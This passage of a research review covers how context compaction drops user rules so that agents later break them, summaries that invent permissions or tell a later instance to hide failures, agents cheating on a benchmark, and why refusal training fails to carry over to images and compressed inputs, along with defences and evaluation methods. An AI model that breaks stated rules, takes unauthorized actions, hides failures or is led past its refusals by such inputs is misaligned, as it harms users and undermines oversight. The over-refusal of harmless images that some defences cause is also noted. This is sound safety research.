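| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 0% | 30% |

With no rule, the models did what the rule would have prohibited in 47% of sessions, because most of these actions are ordinary help unless a company forbids them. Compaction mostly moved agents back towards how they would have acted without the rule. DeepSeek took the prohibited action in 16 of 27 sessions after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it was never given the rule. Chen suggests that compaction can therefore be worse than never stating the rule, but the difference could be chance.

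Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules and by 6 for general norms. Safety training discourages models from revealing social security numbers even when the summary omits that rule, but a company's spending limit exists only in the context. A safety test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

### Is the missing rule really the cause?

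For sessions from five of the models, a language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary left it out. These counts include sessions where Chen had planted text to make the summary omit the rule, which increases the risk.

The two groups of summaries might differ in other ways, so Chen also edited the context directly for one model, GLM-5.1. GLM never broke the rule when it was visible in a full history of about 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that lacked it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, at least for this model. A history of about 5,900 tokens was not long enough to cause violations by itself, but agents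 often have histories many times longer.

Chen also tested whether rule violations depend more on the model that writes the summary or the model that acts on it. Three models wrote summaries, and each summary was given to all three models acting as agents. The table shows violations of the company rules, with 15 sessions for each combination of summarizer and agent.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
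|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because its own summaries usually kept the rule. When it received DeepSeek's or Claude's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. The agent also matters, since DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both received the same DeepSeek summaries. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent doesn't.

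Whether a rule survives also depends on the summarizing software. When Chen used LangMem, an existing tool for summarizing agent histories, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions. A company can't assume that a model whose summaries kept its rules with one tool will keep them with another.

The main objection to Chen's figures is that the summaries had to be very short. In a separate test, when summaries could be up to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke 7% of them. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. Fifteen words is too few to summarize most tasks usefully, so the headline 30% isn't a good estimate for agents with longer limits. Real sessions can be worse, though, because they may be compacted many times. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

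The tasks are also synthetic, and each ends with a request that tempts the agent to break the rule. The results therefore show what happens when a summary drops a rule and a request then tests it, but not how often this happens in real use.

### Rules in much longer histories

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues also tested longer histories and more kinds of instruction. They wrote 15 standing instructions like those users give, some about safety, such as not opening confidential files, and others about style, such as using metric units. They added each instruction to the first user message of 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, for 750 instances per condition. Another model then checked whether each compacted history still contained the instruction.

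The table shows how many instructions survived, by type of history.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Online research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
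| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini received histories of 220,000 tokens and only 300 instances per condition, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

Wang and colleagues report average retention of 17%. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries and that lost nearly every instruction. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words until 500 tokens remain. Without them, the average is about 23%, recalculated from the published figures. Neither average describes a typical product, because the results range from zero to 98% depending on the model, the prompt and the history.

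The chat results may overstate the problem. The researchers built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date. But each instruction began with "For the rest of this session", and many also disappeared from the research histories, which were single continuous tasks at 100,000 tokens.

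Instructions survived more often when they came later. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, summaries of the tool-use histories kept an instruction from the first user message 36% of the time and one from the last user message 80% of the time. Calling the instruction important also helped, but much less reliably.

The researchers measured behaviour by giving gpt-oss-120b a request that tested the instruction and letting it answer freely or use tools. They ran this test for six of the instructions, in the tool-use histories.

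| What the model received | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full history with the instruction at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary with the instruction added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if it had never received the instruction. Even with the full history, it ignored the instruction about a quarter of the time. So length alone can weaken a rule at 100,000 tokens, though it didn't in Chen's much shorter control. The model followed the rule more often when the rule came after a summary than when it had the full history, so compaction can make an agent more obedient if the harness restates the rules.

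Losing an instruction doesn't always change what a model does. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, such as what a change should leave alone. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Yet when the model had to choose between two ways to proceed, it still picked the one that respected the constraint 80% to 86% of the time, apparently because it could guess the right choice in most cases. When the researchers added the constraint after the summary, that rose to 93% to 98%.

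### Realistic tasks and real users

Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source harness, to study agents on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit work derived from the original.

On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules (0.92), although OpenCode prompts the model to keep constraints that should persist. Across all summaries, the models differed greatly in how many rules they left out.

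| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

By the tenth summary, an average of 1.93 rules were missing. Part of this increase probably reflects a change in which models were writing the summaries. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted their histories three to six times as often as Claude, so they wrote most of the later summaries.

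The loss barely showed in the agents' scores. The performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers moved the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can reread its files, but it can't recover the rule against using the internet that way because the rule was never in a file.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and an agent. They used a language model to identify 269 constraints that users had set before compaction, and found that the next summary dropped 19% of them. The loss was 6.2% for constraints describing a feature to build, but about six times as high for instructions about how to work (35.9%) and limits on what the agent could change (36.8%). A second judge found a higher overall loss, 24.5%, and the same broad pattern.

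### Did the lost rules lead to violations?

In both settings, Salle and colleagues compared how often agents broke rules that the summary had dropped and rules it had kept. On ProgramBench, they looked only at runs in which the agent had broken no rule before the first compaction. Agents then broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%).

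Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that lost rules caused violations. The gap was largest for instructions about how to work. Agents broke 4 of the 7 that were dropped and 3 of the 19 that were kept, but seven cases are too few to be conclusive.

Compaction also can't explain much of the cheating on ProgramBench. Of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. The GPT models mostly broke rules after compaction, but their summaries dropped rules so often that the timing is weak evidence about the cause. An agent that is already cheating might also leave the rule out of its summary, so the omission could be a result of the cheating.

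These results are compatible with Chen's much larger effect, because Chen always tested the lost rule with a request that would break it, while half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never came up again. A company can go weeks without noticing that its agent has lost a rule, then suffer serious harm the first time the rule matters.

The study was small and found only a hint of an effect, so a larger study could still find a real effect. The main ProgramBench results on violations come from two programs, and all of those violations involved internet access. All the benchmark runs used one harness, and the models are several generations old by late 2026.

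### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also contain false rules or permissions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested small open models on office and coding tasks, keeping a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, 0.1% to 1.3% of summaries included a permission that the record contradicted, and 1.2% to 2.4% included a restriction that didn't exist. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still described the change as approved.

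Chu then replaced the false permissions with neutral text and reran the agents from the same point. The number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu decided to pool these runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. False permissions were rare in these tests, but an agent that receives one may have no reason to ask again.

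Larger models make related mistakes. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries containing instructions for the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. During training, OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. It reduced the rate in later runs by improving how it graded the models' behaviour.

Woolford and Suzuki show that a summary can unintentionally change an agent's decision. They repeatedly restarted one coding session from the point where the agent had chosen a solution but not yet built it. The agent built it in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary. Most of the summaries included the claim that the chosen approach was impossible, and some agents then treated this as something they had confirmed themselves. With a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent built the chosen solution in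 none of 20 runs. The experiment involved a design decision rather than a safety rule, but a summary could distort a user's refusal of permission in the same way.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest fix is to ask the summarizer more explicitly to keep the rules, but it still drops most of them. When Wang and colleagues told it to preserve every lasting user instruction, retention in the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

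A more reliable approach is to store the rules separately and put them back unchanged after every compaction. Chen calls this Constraint Pinning. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full history.

Pinning can't protect a rule that nobody has stated clearly enough to copy. It also doesn't help the agent judge whether a later message claiming to change the rule is genuine. When Chen added a false notice of a rule change to the recent messages, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of sessions. Labelling the rule as one that messages couldn't override lowered this only to 10%. A developer would need a way to change rules outside the conversation.

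The harness also needs a way to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness put after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions across the three types of history, and models followed 93% to 96% of them.

This extractor did worst on instructions about actions, such as waiting for approval before sending a message, which is the kind of rule that Yue's agent broke. It caught 88% of these instructions on average and 83% in the chat histories. It reads only what the user types, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a document. It also has no step for removing an instruction that the user later withdraws.

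Developers can avoid the search by putting rules in the system message, which many harnesses don't compact. In Chen's tests, compaction didn't increase violations of rules placed there. It raised violations by 50 points when the same rules came in a user's message, by 45 when they came from the agent's stored memory and by 33 when they came from a tool. But users often can't edit the system message, and they set many rules partway through a task.

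Keeping every user message word for word would preserve those rules too. Woolford and Suzuki built a tool that does this and mainly shortens tool calls and their outputs. In their coding test, agents using it kept to their plan in 24 of 35 runs, nearly twice as many as with Pi's summary. They didn't test safety rules, and the tool would shorten the history less if user messages were very long.

These methods keep the rule in the model's context but don't force the model to obey it. Wang and colleagues' agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations after the user repeated the instruction. For the most serious actions, the harness could enforce the rule itself, for example by refusing to delete an email until the user clicks to approve it. This would work whatever the summary contained, but only for rules that a program can check.

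### What current products keep, and what users can read

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code compacts a conversation by replacing it with a structured summary, then reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session. This includes the project's main CLAUDE.md file, where users can write standing instructions, according to claudefa.st, an independent guide. An instruction typed in the conversation may not survive the summary, so users can protect a rule by writing it in that file. They can also still consult the full transcript after compaction.

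OpenClaw summarizes older messages, keeps recent ones and stores the summary in the session history. A user could check the summary there, but an agent that continues immediately may act before anyone has checked it.

Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can't read the compacted state to check whether a rule is still there. OpenAI's compaction guide describes it as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers can still test whether the model follows the rule.

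Some of the conversation may stay readable next to the encrypted item. An example in OpenAI's technical reference shows a user's message preserved in full. Earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said that all user messages would be kept word for word. The current guide says only that the result can include items from before compaction. It also says that with automatic compaction, developers can drop everything before the latest encrypted item to make requests smaller and faster. A developer who does this should send any important rules again as ordinary text, because otherwise the only remaining copy may be in the encrypted item, which nobody outside OpenAI can read.

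## Why does safety training carry over to some representations and not others?

Safety training seems to carry over best when a model can turn an input into something close to ordinary text, as it can with a sharp picture of words. It carries over less well to blurred text, photographs and learned vectors. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none fits every technique. Some failures happen because compression has deleted the rule the model was supposed to follow, not because safety training failed to carry over.

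### Four explanations and their predictions

The best-known explanation is mismatched generalization, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed for text. A model learns most of its abilities from a huge and varied body of data, while its safety training uses a smaller and narrower set of examples. As a result, the model can understand some forms of input that its safety training didn't cover, and it follows harmful requests in those forms because it never learned to refuse them.

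If this explanation is right, making models larger won't solve the problem and could make it worse, since a more capable model can read more kinds of input that its safety training missed. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The explanation also implies that a form of input is most dangerous when a model has recently learned to read it. Before that, the model can't follow a harmful request in that form, and later, developers may have added safety examples.

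Wei and colleagues supported the idea by using it to design attacks that worked on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from attacks that combine several known techniques. But Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data, so they could only guess what it had left out. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because one can always attribute a successful attack to a gap in the training.

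A second explanation is that text that leads to refusal produces activations in a certain region of the model's internal space, while an image or a compressed passage with the same meaning may produce activations somewhere else. A third is that the model detects the harm, but too late or too weakly to change its answer. A fourth, which applies only to rules that a developer or user has put in the context, is that compression has removed the rule.

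| Explanation | What should restore safe behaviour | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training didn't cover this form | Safety examples in the new form | An equally unfamiliar form causes no problem |
| The activations land in the wrong place | Moving them to where the same content lands as text | The model still complies after the move |
| The sign of harm is late or weak | Strengthening it, or restating the request before the model answers | The sign is early and strong in requests that the model answers |
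| The rule is gone | Putting the rule back | The model breaks the rule just as often when it is present |

The first three explanations can all be true of the same failure. The first, mismatched generalization, describes what was missing from training, and the other two describe what happens inside the model as a result.

### The same harm as a caption and as a picture

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports an early test of the second explanation. Xu, Pang and colleagues collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model caption each one. They then asked three open vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption, and counted how often the answer contained nothing harmful.

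When given captions, the models avoided harmful answers about as often as the text-only language models inside them, with differences of less than 3 percentage points. They rarely did so when given pictures. For example, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer for 88.7% of the knife captions but only 5.4% of the knife pictures.

To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues looked for the first layer that raised the probability of "sorry" or a similar word more than that of any other word. Around that layer, the models also attended most to the harmful words in a caption, and blocking that attention there damaged refusal more than blocking it elsewhere. In the same layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were much less similar than their shared meaning would suggest. They conclude that the layers responsible for refusal can't interpret the picture as they would the caption.

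They then added the caption's average activation to the picture's tokens, and the models refused more often, especially when they added it in those layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the caption's activation contains the caption's meaning. The models may have refused because they had in effect received the caption as well.

Their remedy, called TGA, changes how a model learns to use images. For each training picture, it rewards the model when the picture's activations resemble those of a caption. The main term to minimize in each layer j is

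−cos(Īⱼ, C̄ⱼ),

where Īⱼ and C̄ⱼ are the average activations for the picture and the caption. The model also receives a related text as a guide. The training includes no examples of refusing harmful pictures. The table gives the share of answers without harmful content. LLaVA-1.6 and the TGA model use the same language model, Mistral-7B.

| Subject | LLaVA-1.6, caption | LLaVA-1.6, picture | TGA, picture |
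|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 51.9% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Knives | 43.1% | 1.2% | 29.4% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.0% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Alcohol | 32.0% | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Pornography | 26.8% | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Cigarettes | 22.8% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| Blood | 11.7% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

TGA's rates of 9% to 31% are low, but Mistral wasn't very safe with captions either, and TGA reached 53% to 81% of the rate for captions. A method that only carries text safety over to pictures can't be expected to make a model much safer with pictures than it already is with text.

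The test also counts describing a glass of beer as unsafe, though doing so isn't obviously wrong. TGA did about as well as comparable models on ordinary visual tasks, but those tasks don't test whether it would refuse harmless pictures that look dangerous.

### How far are images from text?

A language model has one input vector for each text token in its vocabulary, while a vision encoder can produce vectors anywhere between and beyond them. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, suspected that image vectors bypass safety training because they are outliers. When they replaced each image vector with the vector of the nearest text token, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 7%.

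This supports the idea, but most of the unsafe answers remained. The replacement also throws away much of the image, so part of the drop could come from the model understanding the image less well.

Ding and colleagues also found that training a language model to use images made it less safe even when the prompt contained no image. Xu and colleagues found almost no such loss of safety in their three models. Where this loss occurs, comparing a vision-language model with the text-only model it came from will exaggerate how much the input's form affects safety.

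In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated the cosine similarity between the vision tokens in every layer of Qwen2-VL and the model's input vectors for words such as "violence" and "illegal". Pictures in successful attacks were less similar to these unsafe words than pictures in attacks that the model refused. The gap was small in the early layers and widened with depth. They call this "risk signal dilution".

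But the two groups contained different pictures, and the pictures in the refused attacks may have shown more obvious harm. The comparison also uses input vectors as the reference even for late layers, where the model may represent the same concept differently.

Their repair finds vision tokens that already resemble an unsafe word and adds more of that word's vector to them before the first layer:

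h′ = h + Σ sₖ uₖ/‖uₖ‖,

where h is the token, uₖ is the vector of unsafe word k, and sₖ is their similarity. The sum covers only words whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The effect is a bit like writing a warning label on part of the picture. Wang and colleagues report that the average attack success rate of LLaVA-1.6 fell from 49.4% to 3.6%, with almost no loss of general ability.

Some of the published figures look suspicious, though. On DeepSeek-VL, the rate after the repair is almost exactly 15.3% of the original in many categories. For example, it fell from 50.0% to 7.65% in one category, from 41.04% to 6.28% in another, and from 18.35% to 2.81% in a third. The results for the four competing defences are also nearly constant fractions of the original rates. These fractions would normally vary much more across separate measurements, so another team needs to confirm the size of the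 effect.

### A shift that all images share

An image can also move activations in a way unrelated to harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses when an activation's score along the refusal direction is above 1, and that a harmful text request scores 3 and a harmless one scores −1. If adding an image lowers every score by 3, the harmful request scores 0 and the model answers it. If it instead raises every score by 3, the harmless request scores 2 and the model refuses it. In both cases the gap between harmful and harmless is still 4, and subtracting the shift would restore the original decisions.

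D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a shift of this kind when they applied refusal directions calculated from text alone to images in three models. The shift was clearest in Gemma 3, where safe and unsafe images both lay well towards the refusal side. The researchers estimated the shift by averaging the activations for plain, randomly coloured images. After they subtracted it, unsafe images moved towards refused text and safe images towards accepted text.

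This supports part of the second explanation, since the shift partly hid the difference between safe and unsafe images but didn't remove it. It also fits the finding that attaching a blank image makes some models stricter and others looser.

Real models don't always follow the pattern in the invented example. Gemma 3 refused only 18.2% of the unsafe images and 0.1% of the safe ones, even though its representations of both already lay towards the refusal side. So the refusal direction measured on text can't be the only thing that determines whether a model refuses other kinds of input.

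### Do text and images share the same safety neurons?

Li and colleagues compared ten vision-language models and found fairly small differences between typed requests and pictures of text. They also looked for the parts of each model that cause refusal, searching for individual neurons (single numbers in a model's activations) in the language model that processes both text and vision tokens.

The researchers first used a linear probe to narrow about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates per model. They then set each candidate to its average value on safe requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin its reply with a refusal. They kept neurons whose effect clearly exceeded that of 300 randomly chosen ones. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, the researchers disabled the neurons they had found and repeated the search, for three rounds in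 all.

The procedure found between 48 and 130 neurons per model for harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total. It found between zero and nine when the input was a harmful picture with a neutral question. Gemma-4-31B had none for the pictures, although it refused most of them.

Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful typed requests by an average of 43 percentage points, across conditions with and without images. The drop ranged from 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B to 8 in Qwen3.5-9B. Disabling the same neurons also lowered refusal by about 20 points when the harm was only in the picture. Disabling the visual neurons had no consistent effect on new examples. So refusal of harmful pictures depends partly on the neurons that produce refusal of harmful text, and the models don't seem to have an equally compact mechanism for refusing harmful pictures.

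Pictures of words may activate these neurons more easily than photographs do. Models refused harmless typed questions at most 6.1% of the time when no image was attached. When the question came with a picture of unrelated harmful text, they refused between 10.6% and 59.9% of the time, which in most models was well above the rate for pictures of harmful scenes. Li and colleagues think that reading the words reactivates the safety behavior the model learned from text.

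The neuron results have some weaknesses. In some models, disabling the neurons mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", not the decision to refuse. The claim that safety is more spread out for pictures than for text also rests partly on a test in which researchers removed whole directions from the activations. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. Both drops are too small to show that those five directions contain most of the model's text safety.

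Research on other parts of these models is consistent with this. In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) used the same method on each part and could change refusal by intervening in the text-processing part of a model but not in its image or audio encoders.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

The third explanation requires recognizing harmful inputs and refusing them to be separable, as in the text models discussed earlier. *HARC* (2026) also measures them as separate directions. In vision-language models, *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that directions which identified harmful inputs almost perfectly did not control whether the model refused them.

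A probe that detects harm in an image therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse. The data used to train the probe also matters. If a probe trained on text fails on images, the model may represent harm in a different place for images than for text, as the second explanation says. If a probe trained on images succeeds but the model still complies, the model has the information but it isn't leading to refusal, which is closer to the third explanation. Testing both kinds of probe on the same images would help separate the two explanations.

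Ding and colleagues found that making the model begin its reply with "As an AI assistant," noticeably lowered the rate of unsafe answers. The phrase contains no information about the picture, so it must have made the model either more likely to act on what it had already taken in or more cautious in general. Even with the phrase, some replies started as refusals and then turned harmful after a word like "However".

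### Can training extend refusal to new forms?

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that, in six leading models, safety training on text did not automatically cover harmful intent conveyed visually, so developers can't assume that training on text will be enough.

One option is to use text safety data and help it carry over, as TGA does. D'Incà and colleagues developed a method called MARS that does this without further training. After subtracting the shift that all images share, it strengthens whatever remains in the direction of refusal:

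s = max(0, (h − μ) · r) r,

where h is the activation, μ is the average for plain coloured images, and r is the refusal direction from text. If the activation points away from refusal, s is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, MARS adds a multiple of s, with a limit on its length so that the activation doesn't move far from those of ordinary text.

MARS was tested by asking five models to caption harmful and harmless images, and was compared with SASA, which trains a safety classifier on multimodal data. The table gives the share of harmful images refused, followed by the share of harmless images refused.

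| Model | Unmodified | MARS | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% / 0.1% | 43.3% / 1.3% | 90.0% / 71.1% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% / 0.1% | 68.1% / 7.3% | 64.2% / 15.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% / 0.5% | 70.4% / 10.3% | 60.2% / 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% / 0.1% | 78.5% / 2.2% | 20.1% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% / 0.1% | 51.1% / 0.6% | 65.1% / 13.7% |

MARS made every model refuse many more harmful images. Subtracting the shared shift was essential, since Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless images without it. Refusing even 7% or 10% of them would still be a serious nuisance in a real product. The newest model, Qwen3.5, also became less accurate on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, falling from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues call this "modest over-refusal", which understates a loss of about 13 points. The other four models had no measurable loss on the same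 test.

Developers can also collect safety examples in the new form. The main risk is that the model learns to refuse too much, which seems to depend on how the examples are built. Lee and colleagues studied requests that become dangerous only in combination with a picture. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,400 examples, pairing each of 700 pictures with one harmless and one harmful prompt. The share of safe answers rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 7.0%. Pragma-VL, a much more resource-intensive method, used reinforcement learning on a larger set of examples. It gave safe answers 61.1% of the time but refused 42.3% of the harmless requests.

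The harmless prompts probably helped, because a model can't do well on such pairs by refusing whenever a certain picture appears. The fine-tuning examples were also designed for the kind of harm in the test, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Pragma-VL. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with conflicting instructions, training on a mixture of typed and pictured requests protected a model better than training on either alone.

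For compressed text, developers could train the encoder instead of the model that answers, and reward it for preserving refusal as well as for accurate reconstruction. One way would be to minimize

L = L(reconstruction) + λ KL( P(reply | text), P(reply | vectors) )

on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The second term penalizes the encoder when the decoder's reply to the vectors differs from its reply to the text, including when only one of them is a refusal. The number λ sets how much this counts. As with TGA, the result could only be about as safe as the model is with text, and the encoder would also learn to preserve any jailbreaks that work on text.

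Nguyen and Lin didn't try this, and their repair instead changes the vectors after encoding.

Detecting harm accurately doesn't guarantee that a repair for cache trimming will work. Ni and Lao calculated a harm direction from the keys in the KV cache, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the repair they built on it backfired at its strongest setting.

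These experiments leave large gaps. The image studies trained or adjusted models on photographs, generated scenes and instructions in clear type, not on dense pages or blurred print. None trained a model on harmful requests with most of the vision tokens pruned. The experiments also don't show whether safety examples in one compressed form help with another, for instance whether a model that learns to refuse blurred requests would also refuse the same requests compressed into learned vectors. If each form needs its own examples, developers will have to repeat safety training whenever they adopt a new way to compress input.

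### Which explanation fits which technique?

Most models refuse requests shown as sharp pictures of text nearly as often as they refuse typed ones. The shift that comes with any image could explain much of the remaining difference, including why some models refuse more and others less.

Mismatched generalization and late recognition could each explain the results with blurred text. Both also predict that transcribing the request first would work, so its success doesn't help to choose between them.

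Mismatched generalization explains the effect of token pruning poorly. Pruning tokens by importance weakened refusal, but pruning them at random barely changed how often the model complied. Both methods leave the model with the same unusual number of tokens, so if the unfamiliar input were the problem, they should weaken refusal equally. The explanation based on concentrated attention fits better.

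That seems to conflict with the third explanation. Wang and colleagues say that models comply because the harmful part of an image is too weak, but the pruning results suggest that strengthening it increases compliance. The two claims could both be right if the harmful part contains the instruction as well as the evidence that the request is harmful. Adding the vector for "violence" strengthens only the evidence, whereas concentrating attention on the harmful content strengthens both, and a weakly trained model may then follow the instruction. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

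The second explanation fits learned vectors best, although LLaMA-2 kept refusing most requests even after its activations had shifted away from refusal. Word deletion is different because its output is still text. If it weakens refusal, this is probably because the text has become unnatural or has lost the words that showed the harm.

The idea of mismatched generalization has to be modified to explain why models tend to ignore commands in images. Wei and colleagues assume that a model's willingness to follow instructions generalizes further than its safety training. But that willingness also seems to be limited with images, since instruction tuning increased obedience to typed commands far more than to commands in images.

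Quantization doesn't fit any of the four explanations well. The model receives the content in the usual form, but rounding errors distort the numbers it computes from that content. The best repairs reduce those errors, and more safety examples might do little for a model that can no longer predict ordinary text.

When trimming a cache or summarizing the context makes a model less safe, the cause is usually that a rule was lost. In the controlled test of compaction, putting the rule back into the same summary stopped all violations. Cache trimming can also delete the part of a user's request that shows it is harmful. Safety training should still apply to whatever a summary contains, because a summary is ordinary text. This is consistent with the much smaller damage that compaction did to general norms.

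## How should safety under input compression be evaluated?

The basic test is to give a model the same requests with and without compression, then count how many answers become unsafe and how many become safe. Many published comparisons also change something else, such as whether the model can read the request, how long the input is or whether it includes an image. A good test therefore needs controls that separate these causes from compression. Current benchmarks for compressed input mostly check whether models can still read and answer questions.

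### The same requests, with and without compression

The quantity to measure is the difference between two rates:

effect = (share of unsafe answers with compression) − (share of unsafe answers without it).

A positive effect means that compression made the model less safe. Both rates have to come from the same requests and the same model, which makes this a paired evaluation. A tester could run it as follows:

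1. Choose the harmful requests, some similar but harmless ones, and the main outcome before seeing any results.
2. Send each request as ordinary text and save the answer.
3. Send it again through the compression software, with the settings the product uses. Keep the model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings the same.
4. Have a judge score both answers without knowing which form produced them.
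5. Compare the two scores for each request, then count the changes in each direction.
6. Repeat the uncompressed run to see how many answers change by chance.

The harmful requests should range from ones the model always refuses to ones it often answers. In Nguyen and Lin's study of learned vectors, one Mistral model refused only about 32 of 156 typed harmful requests, so compression could remove only about 32 refusals. If a model refuses every typed request, no other form of input can raise its refusal rate.

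### Did the model understand the request?

Compression can lower a model's overall rate of unsafe answers while raising the rate among the requests it understands. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests as typed text, and the model understands all of them and gives 30 unsafe answers. When the tester sends the same requests as small, blurry images, the model can read only 60 of them and gives 24 unsafe answers. The overall unsafe rate falls from 30% to 24%. If the model never gave a harmful answer to a request it couldn't read, the unsafe rate among the requests it understood rises from 30% to 24/60 = 40%.

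This doesn't prove that compression weakened the model's safety, because the 60 readable requests may not be typical of the 100. The tester should check the model's answers to those same 60 requests as text. If 18 of those answers were unsafe, compression raised the number to 24 and did weaken the model's safety. If 24 were unsafe, the number didn't change for the requests the model could read, and the overall rate fell only because the model could no longer read six requests that had drawn unsafe answers as text.

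Both percentages are worth reporting. The 24% describes the product's current risk, while the 40% is a warning about the next model, which may be able to read the other 40 images.

The tester should use a separate conversation to check whether the model understands the request, because transcribing a request before answering it can make a model much more likely to refuse. The transcription score should cover the words that make the request harmful, not just the page as a whole. A model may refuse to transcribe a harmful request that it can read, so a harmless sentence of the same length, in the same font, size and position, gives a second estimate of legibility.

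### Ruling out other explanations

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of only harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless ones, including some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Some harmless requests should share a subject with the harmful ones, as in Nguyen and Lin's test set, so that a model can't do well by reacting to the subject alone. If compression raises refusals of both kinds equally, it has made the model more cautious without making it better at recognizing harm.

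Removing the same amount of input at random shows whether the selection rule matters, as it did in the pruning study by Wang and colleagues. A single random draw can give an unusual result, so the tester should repeat the removal several times. The same control works for deleted words and cache entries, but it has no obvious equivalent for learned vectors.

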